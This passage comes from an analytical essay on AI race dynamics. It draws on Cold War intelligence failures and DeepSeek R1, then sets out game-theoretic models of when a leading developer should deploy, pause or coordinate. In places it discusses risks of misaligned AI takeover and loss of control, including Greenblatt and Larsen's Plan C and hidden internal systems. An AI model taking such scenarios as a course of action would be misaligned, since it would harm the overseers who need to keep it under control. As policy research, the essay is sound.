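| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| August 24, 1949 | Unchanged |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued a few weeks later that his agency had been off by only a "few months". But the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948 had given mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The test came about ten months before that date and almost four years before the one the agency thought most likely.

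The United States learned of the Soviet test, and so learned that its window had closed, only because it had a system for detecting fallout. The National Security Archive writes that President Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know about the system and had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own nuclear program.

The forecasters' main mistake was underestimating Soviet uranium supplies. The Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, but prewar geological surveys had suggested that it had little ore of its own, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore. A strong clue came from an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The whole United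 States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons could have produced 60 tons of uranium metal. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the calcium suggested two large reactors, but they rejected the idea because they believed the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for them.

Espionage explains part of the surprise but probably not most of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the first test would have come in late 1950 or 1951, still about two years or more before the CIA's most probable date. The CIA's analysts gave spying no weight. In July 1950 they still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies in the Manhattan Project, although a British court had convicted one of them, Klaus Fuchs, that March.

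The analysts could have come close to the actual date without knowing about the spies. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small test reactor, and that it would need as long as the Americans had needed to get from there to a bomb. This gave January 1950 as the report's worst case. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in December 1946. Adding the time the Americans had needed gives August 1949, the month the Soviets tested their first bomb.

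The test ended a monopoly that American officials had expected to last about four more years. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the advice of Fermi and other leading scientists. The CIA closed the office later that year.

### DeepSeek-R1

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to this history for guidance on AI. But Ord (2022) cautions against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to AI, since the bomb involved national programs, while AI may involve several companies and even open academic work. AI's best-known surprise supports this caution, because it came from a company that had published much of its work in advance.

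In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released the reasoning model R1 for anyone to download. By Raschka's measure, the lag was about four months.

Investors were the most surprised. On January 27, after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value. The loss, nearly $600 billion, was the largest any company had ever had in one day.

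Specialists had at least two months' notice. DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024 with an earlier model. On November 20 it opened a preview of R1 to the public and reported results close to those of o1-preview. Alibaba released a reasoning model the following week. Schmidt said the same month that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months. On December 26 DeepSeek published V3, the model underneath R1, with a detailed report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

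Much of the panic came from misreading that last number. It left out the cost of staff, failed experiments and buying the chips, and it was for V3, not R1. Some investors took the number to mean that AI companies would soon need far fewer chips. The large American companies did not cut their spending plans, and by the summer Nvidia's shares had recovered.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud service within ten days of R1's release.

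President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over concerns about personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices. Neither measure affected how fast DeepSeek could build its next model.

Moonshot announced a reasoning model on the same day as R1 and said it matched o1, but few people outside China noticed. A year and a half later, its Kimi K3 became the next Chinese surprise. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the result surprised him less because of a trip to China, where he had met some of the Kimi team. In his view, DeepSeek was unusually quick to switch to reasoning models, while Moonshot was good at the ordinary work of scaling up known methods. A forecaster who learned from R1 to watch for sudden changes of method could still have missed K3.

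### Where the errors came from

In July 2026, Lambert ranked Moonshot's model above Google's and Meta's. People looking for rivals would have considered Google and Meta first, because they usually start with the companies they already know, which in AI are the ones with the most money and chips. There are therefore probably more serious rivals than any list of famous companies suggests, though each unknown company is unlikely to be the one that succeeds.

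Observers also tend to assume that a rival needs whatever they needed themselves. The CIA's analysts measured Soviet progress by the supply of rich uranium ore, but the Soviet Union managed with poor ore. A shortage of advanced chips does limit Chinese developers, but someone who counted only those chips would similarly have underestimated DeepSeek. It trained V3 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

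Silence is harder to interpret. The Americans wrongly took it for progress with Germany and again with the missile gap. When Soviet physicists stopped publishing, the CIA had to rely on old geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet program was slow. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov interpreted silence correctly in 1942, when he noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. American physicists had by then been withholding such papers for nearly two years to protect their results, but the absence of papers showed that they were hiding something.

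Even an open announcement may not convince a suspicious rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Better evidence comes from things a rival cannot easily hide or do without, such as the calcium from Bitterfeld. For AI, Belfield suggests tracking where large amounts of computing power are, what governments spend and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. These signs are easier to check for a country than for a company that rents its chips abroad, and they show a rival's effort rather than its success.

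Some of the people who supply the evidence gain from exaggerating it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". Within American intelligence, the Air Force, which stood to get more missiles, often gave higher estimates than the CIA, while the Army often gave lower ones. AI companies have similar incentives. A developer can attract investors by seeming close to the frontier, and a leading developer that wants government money or lighter regulation benefits if its rivals seem close behind.

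In November 2024, two months before R1, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. R1 and K3 have since shown that Chinese companies are serious competitors, but not that the Chinese government has a crash program for AGI. Lambert reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly committed Chinese AI to open source and to spreading it around the world. A state trying to reach a decisive capability first would have reason to keep its companies' best models private. However, no public evidence rules out a secret Chinese government project alongside the open ones.

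A false belief about a rival can be dangerous. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it may attack first. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could therefore also alarm a foreign government.

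## How long a leader can afford to hold back

A developer that has finished a transformative model can deploy it at once or hold it back to work on its safety. Each month of safety work lowers the chance of a disaster, such as the developer losing control of the system, but also gives a less careful rival more time to deploy first. The leader doesn't know when its window will close, so it can't plan to deploy on the last day.

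### A rule for waiting

Let p(t) be the chance of disaster if the leader deploys after waiting t years, q the chance if a rival deploys first, and h the rivals' combined hazard rate. Suppose that rivals deploy as soon as they can, and that the first deployment decides the outcome. With a steady hazard rate, the leader is still alone after t years with probability e^(−h × t), so the total chance of disaster is

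e^(−h × t) × p(t) + (1 − e^(−h × t)) × q

To find the best t, we can compare the gain and the cost of waiting one more day. The gain is the fall in the leader's own risk, which happens at the rate −p′(t), where p′(t) is the slope of p(t). The cost is that a rival may deploy that day, in which case the world faces a risk of q instead of p(t). Waiting therefore pays as long as

−p′(t) > h × (q − p(t))

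If the leader's model starts out no safer than a rival's, losing the race on the first day would not raise the risk. As the leader's model gets safer, losing would raise the risk more, and each further month of safety work usually achieves less.

Suppose the leader's risk starts at 20 percent and halves about every eight months, so that p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−t). Suppose also that a rival would deploy with a risk of 20 percent, as if it had done no extra safety work. The leader's best wait is then ln(1 + 1/h) years.

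| Rivals' hazard rate per year | Best wait | Chance that a rival deploys first | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2 months | 42% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 50% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 58% | 17.9% |
| Unknown, 1 on average | 10.7 months | 52% | 14.4% |

If the leader deployed at once, the risk would be 20 percent in every row. Even if it waits for the optimal period, the leader loses the race about half the time, so losing would not mean it had chosen badly.

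The last row uses the earlier gamma example. The leader can wait longer than with a known rate of 1, because silence suggests that the rivals are slow. If the rate is known to start at 1 and double every year, the best wait is only 6.3 months.

These numbers only illustrate the rule, since nobody has measured p, q or h for transformative AI. The best wait depends heavily on q, the rival's risk. With a hazard rate of 1, it doubles to 16.6 months if the rival's risk is 10 percent, as it might be if the rival were also careful. If the rival's risk is 40 percent, the leader should deploy at once. Two companies with the same model and lead could therefore reach opposite decisions because one trusts its rivals more, and a leader that underestimates its rivals' care will deploy too early.

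The pace of safety work has less effect on the length of the best wait than on how much the wait lowers the risk. If the leader's risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the best wait is 11.4 months, but it lowers the total risk only from 20 to 19.3 percent.

The example also leaves out theft and agreements, both of which change the hazard rate. If the chance of theft raised the rate from 1 to 2, the best wait would fall to 4.9 months. If an agreement halved the rate to 0.5, the best wait would rise to 13.2 months. The example also assumes that delay itself does no harm, although people whom the technology could have saved may die in the meantime.

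### Holding back a release

A developer can also use its model internally and delay only the public release, as Anthropic did during Project Glasswing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this as a race between defenders, who are preparing for the release, and an adversary looking for a substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ, the adversary succeeds at rate λ and the developer withholds the model for τ years, the chance that defenders finish in time is

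μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

If each side needs six months on average, both rates are 2 a year, and a six-month delay gives defenders a 43 percent chance. Withholding the model forever would raise that only to 50 percent. If the adversary instead needs about six weeks on average, defenders have at most a 20 percent chance, however long the delay. Since delay also has downsides, the best delay shrinks toward zero as substitutes arrive faster.

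### Bostrom's case for a brief pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to wait when the concern is people dying of ordinary causes in the meantime, rather than a rival catching up. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the risk that building it kills everyone, then building it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. Any risk below about 97 percent is therefore acceptable if the only alternative is never to build it.

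The choice is less extreme when waiting can make the launch safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, unless safety improves extraordinarily fast.

His waiting formula is very close to the rule above. In it, h is the yearly chance of dying (1 in 40), and q is 1 because a person who dies before the launch loses everything it could offer. Binder reached a similar result in 2021 in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity.

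In the example with a hazard rate of 1, adding ordinary deaths to the risk of a rival catching up shortens the best wait from 8.3 months to about seven. With no rival, a leader with the same model would wait a little over two years. A close rival therefore limits the wait much more than mortality does.

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and 5 percent a year for five years after that. The best pause ends at one of these slowdowns, after 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent and after 1.3 years if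 it starts at 20 or 50 percent.

Adding a rival shortens these pauses. Suppose the leader's risk starts at 20 percent, a rival's risk is also 20 percent and the hazard rate is 1. With Bostrom's pace of safety work, the waiting rule gives a pause of 3.6 months instead of 1.3 years. The shorter pause still includes the period when safety work is fastest, and it lowers the total risk to about 15.5 percent.

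Bostrom also considers a leader that does not know how risky its system is. Such a leader should launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests in his model can expose a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They help only if the leader is willing to act on a bad result.

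He finds a pause by the leader alone relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months long. The near-ties between Anthropic and OpenAI in October and November suggest that this is still true, at least for released models.

When to pause is also disputed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a leader that uses a twelve-month lead to pause and moves its research computing power to safety, so that safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. If safety research is equally productive at every level of capability and its lessons carry over fully to later models, the leader should pause at the start, because early knowledge protects more of the development that follows. Waiting is better only if stronger models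 make safety research productive enough to justify the risks taken in the meantime. Bostrom's advice to wait depends on such a burst of progress, which he assumes rather than measures.

### Objections to Bostrom's accounting

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full Speed Ahead!* that people care about future generations, and that few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

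Häggström points to cases in which Bostrom's paper favors launching immediately at a 95 percent risk. Bostrom's simplest model does give this result when safety work makes no progress. But when he discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's framework all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. This is a reasonable defense of studying the question, but the paper often states its conclusions, including its comparison with surgery, without that qualification.

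The objection greatly weakens Bostrom's case for hurrying when there is no rival. In a footnote, he cites earlier work showing that very long delays can be best for future generations if they lower the risk of extinction. But the objection does not remove the pressure from a less careful rival. The waiting rule minimizes the chance of disaster. In the example, waiting longer than 8.3 months would raise that chance, so even someone who cared only about future generations would stop waiting then.

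### What different leads allow

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, writes that the options for dealing with AI that pursues the wrong goals depend on the size of the lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario Greenblatt helped write, uses the same letters and adds a Plan S. The table follows the short definitions in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

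| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that both can verify | About ten years in the scenario |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects | Depends on how much the sabotage delays them |
| C | The leader spends its own lead | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Little or none |
| S | Governments shut development down | As long as the shutdown lasts |

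Plans A and B try to lower the hazard rate in the waiting rule, while Plan C mostly takes it as given. The *Distillation of the AI 2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarizes how Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another contributor to *AI 2040*, think a company should carry out Plan C. They assume that a responsible company is ahead and its managers are willing to slow down for several months.

The company keeps improving its models until they can take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to check and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend. Greenblatt and Larsen, like Bostrom, favor a late pause because stronger models can do more of the safety work. After the pause, the company puts the AI in charge of further development. It needs to keep some of its lead for this stage so that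 the AI can also proceed carefully.

They would start the pause earlier if the lead were unusually long or if the leader might lose control of its models before that point. They would also slow down earlier if rivals depended mostly on stolen models and methods. The leader would then lose little of its lead by slowing down, because rivals would have less to steal and would slow down too. The waiting rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes the hazard rate doesn't depend on what the leader does.

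Greenblatt and Larsen write of Plan C that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". Kokotajlo is similarly doubtful about short leads. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his view in a July interview, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

A company could also stop completely and let rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". It could then put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever deploys first. This would make sense if it lowered the rivals' risk enough, but rivals might not use the results, and few chief executives would agree to fall behind. The company would not lose its lead immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to overtake a leader that had stopped.

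### What the lead is for

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks people who want to beat China to AGI what they would do next. If the United States got there a year or two ahead, China would know that AGI is possible, have clues about how to build it and be desperate to catch up. The United States could sabotage the Chinese projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth and then lose its lead. Branwen doubts that governments would take the drastic options. He also rejects the answer that the AGI will think of something, because it may only come up with the same plans that its owners already refuse to carry out.

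Branwen's example is the American atomic monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was never going to launch one. Branwen thinks that once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew Germany had no serious program, they should have asked what the bomb would be for.

As the objection shows, the waiting rule assumes that the first deployment settles the outcome. But a rival may deploy a dangerous system a few months after the leader deploys a safe one. If the leader has only a 50 percent chance of preventing this in the example with a hazard rate of 1, the lowest achievable total risk rises from 15 to 18.6 percent, and the wait that achieves it rises from 8.3 to 15.4 months. A leader with no plan for dealing with later rivals has less reason to hurry, because if it had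 no way to stop them or protect against them, deploying first would only add its own risk to theirs.

Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the leader could give its rivals a method for making AI safe, stay ahead of them indefinitely, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Branwen had already said that governments would probably avoid sabotage, and a leader only a few months ahead may not be able to keep its lead. Regulation could work on domestic rivals, but binding a foreign rival would require an international agreement. Sharing the method requires the least from governments, but a rival that is racing hard will use it only if it doesn't slow development or reduce performance much.

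## Racing when nobody knows how close the others are

The waiting rule takes the rivals' hazard rate as given, but rivals make the same kind of calculation about the leader. Each has to decide how fast to go, how careful to be and when to move while guessing what the others have. In some mathematical models of such races, players who learn more about one another take more risks, and in others they take fewer.

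### A breakthrough that nobody else can see

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) study players who know only about their own success. Each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret. The idea becomes more valuable as the researcher develops it, up to a point, but whoever discloses first gets all the credit. A researcher learns of a competitor only after losing to one.

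Charles Darwin faced this choice in 1856, when he learned of a paper on new species by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. He hesitated between finishing a complete account of natural selection and publishing a short one. In 1858 a parcel from Wallace convinced him that he was about to lose priority, and he decided to publish a sketch.

If breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, every researcher waits the same time m after a breakthrough. The best m satisfies

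L′(m)/L(m) = (N − 1) × λ

where L(m) is the value of the idea after m years of development, N is the number of researchers and λ is the rate at which each has breakthroughs. On the left is the proportional growth in the idea's value, and on the right is the chance per unit of time that a rival discloses first.

Suppose an idea's value after m years of development is m × e^(−m), which peaks at one year. A researcher without rivals would wait the full year. With four rivals who each have breakthroughs at a rate of 0.25 a year, the wait falls to six months and the idea reaches 82 percent of its peak value. With eight such rivals, or four who are twice as fast, the wait is four months and the idea reaches 65 percent. The pressure to disclose early remains even though rivals also develop their ideas first, because if everyone adds the same delay, rivals disclose later but just as often as they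 have breakthroughs.

These results depend on secrecy. If two researchers knew they had made their breakthroughs at the same moment, neither would wait, because each would want to disclose just before the other. Not knowing whether a competitor exists lets researchers wait while their ideas mature. When researchers differ in ability, the more able one waits longer.

By analogy, an AI developer with slow rivals would test its AI system for longer, and tools that speed up everybody's discoveries would shorten everybody's testing. But the publishing model doesn't include shared danger, since a researcher who publishes too early loses some of the idea's value and harms nobody else.

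A rival's silence can also make a player more cautious. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's *Negative Results in Science*, two players receive separate evidence about a risky project, and each wants to invest first. A player whose rival hasn't invested must consider that the rival may have seen bad news. When bad news is more likely to stay private, both players spend longer gathering their own evidence before investing.

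### Clocks that start at different times

Players know slightly more about their rivals in Brunnermeier and Morgan's *Clock Games* (2008). Each learns privately, at its own time, that the moment to act is near, and knows that all players learn this within a certain span of time. No player can tell whether it found out first or last. A player's reward grows while it waits, but once enough of the others have moved, the game ends and the players who haven't moved get less.

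In equilibrium, each player waits a fixed time after receiving its signal, and this wait is longer when the signals are more spread out. A player who knew exactly when the others had received their signals would move an instant before the one whose move ends the game. The others would reason the same way, and this undercutting would shorten the wait. If players can see one another's moves, they still wait at first, but the rest follow as soon as one moves.

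Brunnermeier and Morgan tested this on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley. In each of 16 sessions, 12 students played 45 rounds in randomly chosen groups of six. Every student held an asset whose price rose 2 percent per period, or about every half second. Each period, there was a 1 percent chance that the asset's true value would stop growing while its price kept rising. Some time later, each student received a message that the price was now above the true value. The round ended when three of the six had sold. Those three received their selling price, and the others received only the true value. Students sold by moving the pointer into a box without clicking, because students in pilot runs had listened for one another's mouse clicks.

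The experiment had three versions. The messages arrived over 90 periods in two of them and over 50 in the third. In one of the 90-period versions, students could also see each sale. The table gives averages, in periods, over the last 25 rounds.

| | 90 periods, sales hidden | 50 periods, sales hidden | 90 periods, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait after the message, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
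| Wait of the first seller, observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Wait of the third seller, observed | 12.3 | 6.7 | not comparable |
| Gap between second and third sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Time from the true value's peak to the end of the round, predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Time from the true value's peak to the end of the round, observed | 43.3 | 26.5 | 32.3 |

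The students waited, and they waited longer when the messages were more spread out. When they could see sales, the second and third sellers followed the first within a few seconds. If AI developers behaved like this, one public launch could prompt several other companies to launch systems they had been holding back.

The theory's exact predictions were less accurate. The observed waits leave out students who were still waiting when the round ended, so they are too short. After correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated a wait of about 17 periods in the 90-period version with hidden sales and 11 in the 50-period version. Spreading out the messages had a smaller effect than the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that visible sales shorten the first seller's wait, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

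Some students sold before they had received any message. In more than 10 percent of the rounds in each 90-period version, three students had sold before the true value stopped growing. The longer it kept growing, the more likely students were to sell early, although in theory this should not matter. They may have been locking in a gain that already seemed good enough. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* replicated the main results with two other groups. It also found shorter waits than predicted, but the waits moved toward the prediction with practice, which players in a race to transformative AI would have little chance to get.

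### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a danger that all the teams share. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

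The safety level of the winning team depends on what the teams know:

- If they know nothing about capabilities, not even their own, s = μ/(e × n).
- If each knows only its own capability x, s = x/(e × n − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead of the best team over the next.

If a formula gives more than 1, the winner is completely safe.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 both choose full safety if neither knows anything. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a point of risk in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

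Now suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and both know it. The weaker team can win by giving up just over 0.2 more safety than the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the weaker team would choose slightly less than 0.7 and win. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety fell to 0.2, because the weaker team would then have to accept certain disaster to win. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

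| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.3 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.4 | Average over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Full knowledge of each other's progress is dangerous when the race is close but harmless when one team is far ahead, because the weaker team then cannot win even by skipping all precautions. On average, the danger in close races outweighs the safety in the others, so the teams would be better off not knowing how close the others are.

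Ignorance reduces the risk less when there are more teams. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, the average risk is 60 percent if teams know no capabilities, not even their own, and 67 percent if all capabilities are public. Lower enmity can also make it safer for teams to know every capability than to know only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both capabilities are public. Knowing neither is still safest, at 50 percent.

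The result depends on the assumption that teams choose their safety levels without being able to make a deal, so information about a rival's capability only helps them judge how tempting it is to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that keeping capabilities secret can also make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, focusing on races between countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites their work for the idea that changing what players know can promote cooperation. Keeping everyone ignorant therefore isn't necessarily the best policy.

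Abraham and colleagues at RAND model a race without this ignorance, in which two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. If the benefit of being first is larger than the perceived risk of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Countries can therefore end up in a race that both would like to leave, even if they fully disclose their capabilities.

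### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what two companies would need to know about each other.

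In the model, both companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and they cannot restart. As long as either is still developing the technology, there is a chance each month of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. This chance is higher the more advanced the leading technology is. Once one company has stopped, the other stops when the chance of disaster in the next month exceeds the percentage that another month of progress would add to its profits.

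If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes past that point, because either company can end it there by stopping and knows that the other will then stop too. Competition still does some harm, since a company without a rival might have stopped earlier.

The result changes if it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped. A company that stops alone loses ground, while its rival keeps raising the risk for both. If noticing takes long enough, each company may keep going because it expects the other to, and the race then continues until disaster is certain. If companies notice quickly, the race always ends, but each would prefer to stop second, so both go somewhat too far. As the average time it takes to notice a stop falls, this excess falls in proportion.

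The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that its rival will never stop. If this suspicion is strong, both companies race until disaster. If it is weak, two companies that are both willing to stop will almost always do so. In between, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can make things worse because a company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first. An early stop becomes stable again only when monitoring is faster still.

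A company that suspects its rival would never stop has the same reason to race whether or not the suspicion is true. Two companies that would each stop if the other did can still race to disaster if each thinks the other would keep going regardless.

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written the same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

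In this scenario, companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies can go. Their AI models pose no danger as long as safety research can handle them, but beyond that level disaster can strike at any time. If this risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can slow to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

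The paper first assumes that each company can see the other's progress, then lets both hide new models for a fixed time before deployment. This lag allows a company that secretly breaks a joint slowdown to build a lead before its rival reacts, and the company gains more when the lag is longer.

An example shows how much the lag can matter. Suppose a year of full-speed research multiplies a company's profits by 2.7, while a year of full-speed research by its rival cuts them by 55 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as the companies can, and they value profits a year away about a quarter less than profits today. If the hazard rate is constant once models pass the safe level, the paper's formulas give these limits:

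| Hazard rate per year above the safe level | Longest lag at which a joint slowdown holds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.30 | 30 months |
| 0.50 or more | Any |

At a hazard rate of 0.12, a slowdown would hold with a lag of six weeks, like Claude Mythos Preview's, but not with one of seven months, like GPT-4's. The numbers in the example are invented, so they show only that a few months' difference in the lag can determine whether a slowdown holds.

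The temptation to cheat is probably larger in reality than in the model, where a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. An AI company can use a hidden AI system to speed up its own research, which would lengthen a short secret lead. A hidden system could also cause a disaster inside the company.

### Sharing the findings

A developer that publishes its methods shows rivals how far ahead it is and also lets them use those methods. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every company immediately publishes each finding about capabilities. No company can get ahead, so the window is always zero and nobody gains a commercial lead by hurrying. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so the company bears the full danger that its research creates. In the model, this slows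 the companies to the pace they would choose if they coordinated.

Gan models three companies that start with AI able to automate the engineering of AI systems and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the computing power they use for capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

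Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose this speed. The more useful result is about the two reasons companies race, which are that each wants the prize for being first and each bears only part of the danger it adds. If the contest for the prize is removed first, more than 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. But the contest's share depends on which reason is removed first, because a company that bore the full danger would also care less about the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

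In practice, publication is late and incomplete, as Gan points out, and foreign rivals can read it too. If companies share only some of their findings, a company can still get ahead by keeping its best ones to itself.

Companies are more likely to accept audits than to publish everything. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The accord would not slow the race in Gan's model, because companies would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still lower the risk at a given speed. For instance, if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

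### Not knowing whether the race can be won

Players may also be unsure about the technology itself. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far apart the countries are in the race, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain each country is about what it takes to succeed.

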